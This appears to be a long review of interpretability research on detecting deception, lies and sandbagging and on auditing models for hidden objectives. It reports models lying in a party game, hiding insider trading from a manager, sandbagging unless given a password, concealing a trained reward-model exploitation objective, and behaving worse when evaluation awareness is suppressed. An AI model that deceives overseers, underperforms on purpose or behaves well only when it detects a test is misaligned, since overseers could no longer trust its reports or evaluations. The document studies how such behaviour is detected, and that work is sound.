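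Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four answer options.

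Setting a relevant latent to zero had almost no effect. In one example, a latent for natural selection and adaptation was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, but the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability after the researchers set the latent to zero. The model confidently chose a wrong answer only when they forced the latent to about −20. A negative value adds a signal that the SAE would never produce itself, so this is closer to disrupting the model than to deleting a fact. A random direction worked as well as the latent's own in one of the two models, but much less well in the other.

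When it used several latents at once, the method removed about as much knowledge as RMU, an existing fine-tuning method. It did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects but less to the prediction of ordinary text. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reported a modified procedure that preserved harmless knowledge better than both RMU and the original SAE method. The early negative result therefore depended partly on how researchers used the latents.

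### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Marks doubts that even a perfect dictionary would have won, and says these experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that latents are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain more information than it does. The model's concept of harm may also differ slightly from the one in the labels. A linear probe can fit the labels' version, while an accurate SAE would give the model's version. The commenter suggests predicting whether the model will refuse, a test that might favor SAEs.

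The 113-task study may also have put SAEs at a disadvantage. It used one layer for every task, chosen because the rival methods did best there. If the model represents a concept clearly only at another layer, a linear probe can still combine many weak clues at the chosen layer, but a probe limited to a few SAE latents can't. According to one reply, this criticism is valid in principle, but the effect is probably not large.

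Nanda replies to Marks that safety teams need to detect harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have accepted a slightly lower score from the SAEs, but he thinks the gap is large enough to mean they failed to find the right concepts. He also says his team disagreed about how much weight this one experiment deserved.

Marks would consider it a fair test if people used their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. The experiment in which o1 ranked latents by relevance was similar, but used a model instead of people, and the gains were small. It covered only three tasks and relied on automatic labels, so it isn't conclusive.

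Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research lower priority, at least for a time. They say their probing results alone would not have led them to do so. They also cite negative results on other detection tasks, on steering and on unlearning; Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception; and known faults such as low sensitivity. They kept SAEs as one of their tools and still considered some research on them valuable, particularly on why SAEs fail.

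### Exposing faults in the data

The same studies found SAEs useful for discovering what a classifier had learned. When the DeepMind team looked for latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best seemed to detect question marks. The harmless prompts included some questions, but every harmful prompt was an instruction. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison, and these corrections probably helped the linear probe as well.

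Bricken and colleagues found a more dangerous shortcut. Their classifier treated requests for academic formatting, such as an abstract or a length of 2,000 words, as evidence that a prompt was harmless. The researchers wrote three such requests and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier that used latents and the one that used raw activations both labeled almost all of the resulting 900 prompts harmless, so the SAE had revealed a weakness in a detector that didn't use an SAE. When the researchers looked for shortcuts in the raw activations instead, they found phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often.

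Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in public datasets. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent for punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI text more often ended with a period. Another latent led them to wrong labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. On those sentences, this single latent was more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the wrong labels.

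The team later found the same faults without an SAE, by running an ordinary linear probe over a large collection of text and reading the passages where it scored highest. Kantamneni and Engels found the SAE considerably easier to use, because tools for browsing and labeling its latents already existed. They also point out that someone examining a single probe direction might miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important, while an SAE probe lists its latents separately.

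*Position*, a 2026 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, generalizes from results like these. It argues that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers know, but are especially good at discovering ones they don't. Deception falls between the two, since developers know what they are looking for but have few labeled examples of it.

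## Detecting lies, deception and sandbagging

Lies are harder to label than harmful requests, which people can usually identify just by reading them. A false answer may be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a story, depending on what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Researchers have to decide which answers were deceptive before they can score a detector, and poor labels can make the score misleadingly high or low.

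### How researchers decide that a model deceived

Smith and colleagues suggest distinguishing strategic deception from a reflex by testing whether the behavior changes with what the target believes. A dog that whines to get into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical, probably has a habit rather than a plan to deceive. The same is probably true of a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. A detector that misses this model could still catch one that deceives strategically.

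Role-play also makes deception harder to label. Models seldom deceive unprompted, so researchers usually give them a role in a fictional scenario. One benchmark prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with descriptions of its own posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. If the model is not trying to deceive anyone, a perfect detector of deceptive intent should not flag the response, but the benchmark would count this as a miss.

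A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept that identity under ordinary questioning, although it readily dropped roles that were obviously fictional. The researchers conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false answers were not lies.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent by looking only for lies, which they call knowing falsehoods. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation contains it, for example in a tool's output; the model states it once researchers remove the pressure to lie; or the model's training required learning it. This approach does not cover true but misleading statements, and it leaves open whether a fictional character's lie should count.

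The tests of SAEs and transcoders on deception use a mixture of labels:

| Test | What counts as deceptive | Where the deception comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play scenarios | GPT-4o judges the answer deceptive | A character with a reason to lie |
| Insider-trading report | GPT-4o judges that the report hides a tip | Pressure to make profits |
| Instructed sandbagging | The final answer differs from the one the model worked out | An explicit instruction |
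| Secret Agenda game | The model denies its assigned role | A game in which lying helps it win |
| Hidden key | The model withholds a key | An explicit instruction |
| Liars' Bench | The answer contradicts a belief the model showed elsewhere | Instructions, special training or a harmful request |
| Sandbagging game | The model scores higher when given a password | Training by a red team |

The insider-trading reports come closest to strategic deception without instructions to deceive, but even there the model plays a trading bot named Alpha. No test in the table involves a model that developed a hidden goal by itself.

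### Probes on Llama 3.3 70B

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compared raw activations with SAE latents on Llama 3.3 70B, using two training sets that were not meant to be realistic.

The first training set consisted of paired prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one. The same true statement followed both prompts. The researchers ignored the statement's last five tokens so that the rest could still have ended truthfully or falsely. The instruction to be dishonest should prepare the model to deceive, but the set contains no actual deception. The second training set contained the model's own honest and deceptive answers in role-play scenarios, such as a student explaining to a professor why an assignment was late.

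In a more realistic test, the model managed investments under pressure to make money and received an illegal tip about a merger. It traded on the tip in 25% of runs and then wrote a report to its manager. Of these reports, 336 hid the tip, 669 admitted it, and 324 were ambiguous. When a report did not clearly admit the tip, the manager asked whether the model had known about the merger, and the model denied it 96% of the time. In the sandbagging test, a prompt told the model to answer questions about dangerous knowledge incorrectly and other questions normally.

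A linear probe trained on the paired prompts had an AUROC of 0.964 on role-play, 0.999 on the trading reports, 0.974 on the replies to the manager and 0.983 on sandbagging. At a threshold that only 1% of answers to ordinary requests exceeded, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

A developer should expect more false alarms than this in situations where a model might lie. The probe often scored honest answers above the threshold when the scenario involved deception. In one example, an employee's confession to exaggerating their role in a project scored higher than almost every ordinary answer. The probe therefore seems to respond partly to deception as a topic, a problem that also affects latents. The results also depended on the method. Counting the ambiguous answers as honest or deceptive reduced the AUROC on role-play to 0.913, and when the activations were read two layers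 later, the probe caught almost no deceptive answers in either trading test.

The researchers dropped another test because they couldn't label its responses as honest or deceptive. An auditor asked Llama about questionable tasks it had done at a fictional company, and about half the time Llama didn't mention that it had mass-produced positive comments about a colleague's work. The probe's AUROC was 0.872, but Llama's private reasoning suggested that it hadn't realized the task was questionable, so the probe might not have been detecting deception.

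Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on latents from an SAE that Goodfire had made for this model. Training on the paired prompts did not work well, so they used the role-play answers. On every test, the SAE probe had a lower AUROC than a probe trained on raw activations from the same answers. It also gave many ordinary answers higher scores than deceptive ones.

A wrong label can't explain this result, because the classifier never used the labels. Splitting and absorption are also unlikely to fully explain it, since a classifier with access to all the latents can combine the ones that share a concept. Either the SAE lost information about deception, or the classifier learned misleading cues from the role-play answers. Google DeepMind researchers separated these possibilities for harmful requests by training a probe on the SAE's reconstruction. Goldowsky-Dill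 and colleagues reported no such test, so we can't tell from their result which explanation is right.

Misleading cues can produce a large gap even without an SAE. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used the same data sets with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on raw activations from the role-play answers had an AUROC of 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. They also trained probes on the test data, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. These probes scored at least 0.869, so those directions contained the information and the original probe had relied on the wrong ones.

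Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each direction and judge whether it would be useful in new situations. A probe limited to the 19 best directions scored 0.881 on the trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. A similar filter might help an SAE probe, whose latents already come with descriptions, but it would depend on those descriptions being accurate.

### When "deception" latents stay silent

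An alarm based on one labeled latent is a different test, because it fails if the label is wrong or if another latent fires instead. *The Secret Agenda* describes such a test by a group of independent researchers. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams, and gave each model an invented record of the first rounds and the role of the hidden Fascist leader. Other players demanded to know the model's team, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. The rules forbade lying, but the incoming president could pardon a liar.

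All 38 models lied at least once. This shows that the game can make many models lie, but not how often they do it, since each model had only 2 to 30 trials. A model that lied 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials.

The researchers then looked at latents from Gemma Scope. Those labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one latent, labeled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. The same deception latents also did not activate on selected examples of insider trading.

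Several errors could explain this. The labels may be wrong or too broad, so that a latent named "deception and betrayal" activates on stories about traitors but not on a player's short denial. A more specific latent, perhaps one for secrecy, may have absorbed these cases. The dictionary may have no latent for lying about one's own role. The model may also treat the denial as a legitimate move in a game, in which case there may be no deceptive-intent feature to find.

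The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the paper gives no firing rates for the latents and no matching set of honest answers. Even the secrecy latent is hard to interpret without that comparison, since the game is about secret roles and the latent might also fire when a model tells the truth. A linear probe trained on lies and honest answers from the game would show whether the activations distinguish them. If they do, a second probe on the reconstruction would show whether the SAE preserves the difference. Researchers could then look for the latents that carry it.

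### Steering away from lies

The same group tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by changing the strength of more than 100 latents related to deception. They used a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs. The model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, whether they turned the latents all the way down or all the way up. Changing latents for bananas, a simpler concept, did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

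If a latent is inactive while a model lies, switching it off changes nothing, so the steering result may have the same cause as the detection result. Several latents might also serve the same function. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports three such latents. Suppressing any one left unrelated tasks intact, while suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the model's answers to placeholder text. Testing deception latents one at a time could therefore miss an effect that appears only when several are suppressed together. Some of the "deception" latents may also respond to the topic without influencing what the model writes, like some latents in the steering experiments described earlier.

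*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* reports much more successful steering. In its experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B received a random key and an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user then asked for the key. Suppressing ten latents together made the model reveal the key in every case where it had previously withheld it. Suppressing only the two labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" also worked in every case, while suppressing control pairs from the same list of deception latents worked in 45.8% of cases on average.

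This doesn't show that the latents control lying. The model was following an instruction to keep a secret, and suppressing its latents for secrecy may have made it overlook the instruction. The researchers had also listed only latents that changed an answer when steered, so some success was guaranteed. Amplifying the top ten made the model hide the key in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal the key in 50% of the cases where it had hidden it. Strong steering may have partly disrupted the model.

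### Making a trade is not telling a lie

*The Secret Agenda* also reports a positive result from an insider-trading task. The researchers gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found the trade without making it, or did neither, which they called a refusal. In two-dimensional maps of the SAE latents, the trades and refusals formed separate clusters, both with this model's SAE and with one made for an 8B model.

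The paper treats this as evidence that unlabeled latents can distinguish deceptive responses from compliant ones. But an illegal trade isn't a false statement, and the researchers didn't compare lies about a trade with honest reports of it. In the 8B model, the latents that differed most concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. One would expect these topics if the latents distinguish writing an order from declining to write one. Ma and colleagues found that inserting a few words could activate many "reasoning" latents chosen by a similar comparison, and words about prices and orders might likewise activate the latents here.

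Clusters on a map also don't give a false alarm rate. The researchers didn't train a classifier and test it on new prompts, so the result shows only that the latents carry some information about the model's response. It isn't evidence for or against using SAEs to detect lies.

### Four kinds of lie in Gemma 2 27B

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained seven types of probe on raw activations and SAE latents from the same layer of Gemma 2 27B. Most of the probes learned from 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. The researchers then tested them on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark:

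- In the convincing game, an instruction tells the model to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In the gender test, training gives the model a belief about the user's gender, and it denies knowing it.
- In the harm-pressure choice test, the model picks a wrong answer to a question that could help someone build a weapon.
- In the harm-pressure knowledge test, the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

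The table shows AUROCs for ordinary linear probes trained on the separate examples, and scores for probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. The second group of probes uses the activation after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. The researchers supply the answer "No" to this question.

| Test | Separate training, raw | Separate training, SAE | Same-test training, raw | Same-test training, SAE |
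|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm pressure, choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

With separate training, the SAE latents did as well as raw activations or slightly worse, but neither worked well enough to be useful. In the knowledge test, a lie outscored an honest answer in only about a third of pairs, so the probes had learned a signal that usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Similar scores are weak evidence that two detectors are equally good when both perform near or below chance.

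The probes trained on the same test are more informative, because their scores on raw activations and SAE latents differed by at most 0.03. The SAE seems to have kept most of what a linear probe could use to recognize these lies, so lost information can't explain most of the failure. The main problem was transfer from one kind of lie to another, which also affected raw activations. The study can't show whether latents were missing, absorbed or mislabeled, because its classifiers could combine all 131,072 latents and didn't use their labels.

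Moustafa and colleagues name harm pressure as the main exception, where SAE latents improved the scores of some probes, but no probe's AUROC rose by more than 0.01 in either harm-pressure test. The gains were mostly in recall, the share of lies caught at a fixed threshold. In the knowledge test, recall for a probe that uses pairs of inputs rose from 0.20 to 0.36, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48. A probe can catch more lies at a fixed threshold by labeling more answers as lies, including honest ones. The researchers ran no significance tests and used one SAE at one layer, so differences this small may be due to chance.

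The harm-pressure labels are also open to doubt, because a wrong answer under harm pressure may sometimes be a clumsy refusal rather than an attempt to deceive. When Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of the choice test on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to admit this. The benchmark's prompts have since changed, and other models may behave differently.

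### SAEs after the sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a contest run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team made five models, and a blue team had to find out which ones were sandbagging. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were. The red team had trained both from Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless they received a password. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, while Oak did it only on hacking challenges. The other three models were benign, but the red team made one overuse double negatives and another switch languages to attract false suspicion.

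This study has unusually solid evidence of hidden ability because the rules required a sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given the password. This evidence doesn't show that the models were deceiving strategically. Imitating a weaker model could be a reflex, and the researchers say their models may not represent themselves as underperforming on purpose.

When the blue team wasn't allowed to train the models, it judged only one of the five correctly and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. Linear probes for deception had given Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also fired on the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Once training was allowed, a single correct example restored Cedar's full performance on a task, and the team identified Cedar as sandbagging. Benign models sometimes improved after such training too,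 and the team still judged only two of the five correctly.

The blue team didn't use SAEs during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterward, when everyone knew the answers, researchers applied Goodfire's SAE for the original Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active latents had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. The original model's top latents had fewer labels like these and more about step-by-step mathematics and logic.

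One latent in Cedar looked especially relevant. It was labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", and its activation rose more from ordinary chat to the evaluations than it did in the original model or in Cedar with the password. However, it was not among the most active latents, so the blue team might never have noticed it. It was also less active than usual on Cedar's ordinary chat, and the difference on evaluations appeared only after the researchers corrected for this. How strongly it activated was only weakly related to how much Cedar was sandbagging.

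The original model's most active latent on the evaluations had a label about explaining why the assistant can't fulfill an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. This latent was not among the top 20 on ordinary chat. An auditor who found it in an unknown model could easily have mistaken it for evidence of sandbagging.

Nobody knows how often such mistakes would happen. The researchers applied the SAE only to the two sandbaggers and their original model, because the three benign models came from other base models. They also knew which models were sandbagging when they judged whether a latent looked suspicious. If chance differences made just one latent in 1,000 stand out, an analyst using a dictionary of 65,000 latents would still have about 65 to choose from, and some of their labels would probably suggest concealment or error.

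A fair test would give analysts several sandbagging and benign models made from the same original, without telling them which were which. It would need more than a few benign models, because even if analysts cleared three out of three in a repeat of this game, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence).

The results also aren't enough to identify an SAE error. Goodfire trained the SAE before Cedar and Oak existed, so it may lack latents for anything their training added. The suspicious latents may have misleading labels, or latents about particular tasks may have absorbed sandbagging. Sandbagging might also be a trained reflex with no feature of its own. The linear probes' success on Cedar suggests that its activations differed in a way related to deception, but the same probes' scores did not rise when Oak was sandbagging.

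### Newer probes and what they leave for SAEs

More recent probes give stronger evidence that activations can reveal lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained knowing falsehoods. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens at once. They tested it on agents instructed to pursue a hidden task while doing ordinary work. On one set of these tasks, their best probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

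They also trained two models with different hidden goals and had both deny, in the same words, having one of those goals. The denial was a lie for one model and true for the other. Their probe distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.995. Some of this separation could come from other differences between the models, but they had trained the probe on unrelated lies, so it probably detected something connected with lying.

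This method would also suit SAEs, though the study did not test them. Given two identical denials, one honest and one a lie, a latent for lying should fire only on the lie, while a latent that responds only to secrecy as a topic should fire about equally on both. An SAE trained on one layer may still be at a disadvantage, because the successful probe combined information from several layers.

Either tool could have a high AUROC and still be a poor alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979 on recorded agent runs. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%.

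## Auditing a model with autoencoders and with newer tools

A monitor has to work on every conversation it reads, including those nobody suspects. An investigation usually begins with a transcript in which a model has already done something odd, and the auditor wants to know why. A latent that is often wrong can still help the auditor if it suggests an explanation that another method can test.

Suppose an auditor picks out 50 latents that are unusually active on a suspicious transcript, and only five of them point to something real. If each takes an hour to test, the auditor spends 45 hours on false leads but keeps the five real ones. If the tests wrongly confirm 5% of false leads, the auditor also ends up with about two false findings, so a long list of leads needs strict tests.

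Most SAE errors do less harm in auditing. A wrong label wastes one test, and a split concept produces several leads instead of one. A missing latent loses a lead, but another tool may supply it. The exception is an audit that finds nothing, which is no better evidence of safety than an alarm that doesn't go off.

The test also must not depend on the latent's label, because steering alone can't confirm that the label is right. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to confirm their findings with evidence that doesn't rest purely on interpretability concepts. They would be less convinced by a latent that affects the model and whose top passages suggest evaluation awareness than by a finding that steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluations makes the model blackmail people more often.

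### A model with a planted objective

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic staged an investigation of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a network that grades a language model's answers during training, and it can have biases that the language model could learn to exploit.

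Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the model's training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe would have found only a symptom. The goal of the audit was to discover that the model knew of these biases and was exploiting them.

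Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the model's training data. The team that failed could only converse with the model.

It is hard to separate the SAEs' contribution from that of the training data. Nanda and colleagues point out that the data included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to semantic search, which finds passages by meaning and doesn't require an SAE. They doubt this would work in a real case, because if a model developed a hidden goal by itself, its training data might contain no document that describes the goal. They still consider the study valuable and list extracting a hidden goal among the useful results of SAEs.

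A later Anthropic study replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the synthetic documents. Kissane and colleagues found the same dependence on training text for refusal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE may act as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. They also worry that it will lack concepts that are rare in its training text, or that a model forms by connecting facts from many documents.

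### SAE latents in audits of Claude

Anthropic also uses latents to investigate the models it releases. According to its June 2026 research update, its researchers typically start with transcripts of concerning behavior and look for important latents active in them, such as ones for distress or evaluation awareness. They can then use those latents as probes on other transcripts or include them in attribution graphs, which estimate how much each latent influences an answer.

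Finding the right latents takes a lot of work. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, researchers used contrastive prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. These prompts differ in the property of interest, and latents active on both are discarded. For example, an auditor might present the same task once as a test and once as real work. A latent that responds only to the wording of the test prompt would also remain, as happened with many "reasoning" latents, so the auditor still has to test the selected latents.

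In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers used latents to test an explanation suggested by another tool. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. Text descriptions of its activations, from a tool explained below, suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Latents for "ends with 91" were active from the original problem onward, and they influenced the final answer more than a latent for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. References to deception appeared only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned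 to deceive.

Researchers can also use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior dropped to 0%. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%, according to Nanda and colleagues. This suggests that the original score partly reflected the model's ability to recognize a test, assuming the vector only suppressed evaluation awareness. If the vector also contained concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the bad behavior. Nanda and colleagues think this is unlikely here but say that researchers need to check for it.

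The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from an SAE. Nanda and colleagues, who had worked on SAEs, would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against a concept as abstract as evaluation awareness. Two well-chosen prompts may be enough once auditors know which concept they want to change.

### Averaging over a whole turn

A turn-averaged SAE gives an auditor fewer latent activations to examine. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, whose early results appear in the same June update, average the residual stream over every token in a message and train an SAE on the averages. For a 500-token message, an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 50 produces 25,000 latent activations, while a turn-averaged SAE with the same L0 produces 50.

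The team trained ordinary and turn-averaged SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, using real chatbot conversations. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of the correct 88. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE's most active latent was more useful for an auditor because it concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

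Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two sets of latents on a sample of messages:

| | Turn-averaged SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the right message from ten, using only its latents | 74% | 95% |
| Preferred as a complete description of the message | 77% | 23% |

The ordinary latents were better at identifying a message partly because they often correspond to specific phrases in it. That is of little use to an auditor, who can already read the message. The judge's preference for turn-averaged latents is more relevant, but the judge only compared descriptions, so its choice doesn't show that the latents match anything the model uses.

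Averaging can also hide a feature that is active on only a few tokens. Suppose a feature for deception has a strength of 5 on 10 tokens of a 1,000-token report and is inactive on the rest. Its average strength is 0.05, and features with higher averages could easily push it off the list. The method is therefore better at detecting properties that persist through a message than a lie told in one sentence.

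### Describing activations in text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation:

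x → description → x̂

As with an SAE, training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The verbalizer could also encode information in its choice of words that only the reconstructor can decode. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary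 meaning of the text.

NLAs also have reconstruction error. Those in the study explained between 60% and 80% of the variance, for an FVU between 0.2 and 0.4. This is similar to the error of a large SAE, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the team scaled all activations to the same length. An auditor can't see a concept that the verbalizer leaves out, just as an auditor using an SAE can't see a concept that has no latent.

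An NLA, however, has no fixed list of concepts, so a concept doesn't have to be common enough to get its own latent, and an auditor doesn't need to label anything. During the audit of Opus 4.6, these advantages helped researchers explain why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

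The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is strong confirmation, because the examples exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions are accurate.

### False statements in the descriptions

NLA outputs can contain false claims, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For example, one output described a text about Korean historical records as citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of Korean royal annals that the text did not mention. The team used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check claims in NLA outputs against the original texts and found that a substantial share were false. This share stayed roughly constant during training.

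Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least about a related subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

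Auditors therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes. This works well if the errors are random, but it can't remove a bias that affects every description. For the first stage of training, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about and write the summaries. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. If Claude tends to imagine that models think about being tested, for example, the verbalizer might repeat that theme across many tokens.

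Reading the text is enough to check a claim about the text, but claims about the model's thoughts need another test. The team tested some of them by steering the model. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt showed a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer to give, so it seems to have changed something the model used to decide. But the behavior was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through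 Anthropic's public interface.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to train and run. Training one for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the first stage. Each description requires about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and linear probes need much less compute to run on long transcripts.

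### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects a test without mentioning it. They described the activations of 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. Another model graded the descriptions and agreed with two of the authors on 97% of a sample of 186.

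The measure classified the model as aware of being evaluated in only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the team checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. The rate rose when they steered the model toward evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate stayed the same or fell, though several of these differences were small enough to be noise.

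These checks support comparisons between tests but not the absolute percentages. With 50 descriptions per response, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per description would make about 5% of responses look aware of being tested. The measure can also miss awareness. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it in writing. These remarks took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, so the randomly sampled tokens usually fell elsewhere. Even descriptions of tokens next to the remarks didn't refer to a test.

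### Auditing the hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Marks and colleagues' model to compare NLAs and SAEs directly. They trained one of each on activations from the same layer, using general text that contained none of the synthetic documents. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools and asked it to find the cause of the model's strange behavior. Claude succeeded if its report established that the model knew its biases were recognized faults of reward models.

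Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the descriptions of the activations behind the answer, some of which referred to "known reward model biases". SAEs did not reliably help, whichever other tools they were combined with. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but the auditor needed one for the general concept of a reward-model bias, and its absence made the audit less likely to succeed.

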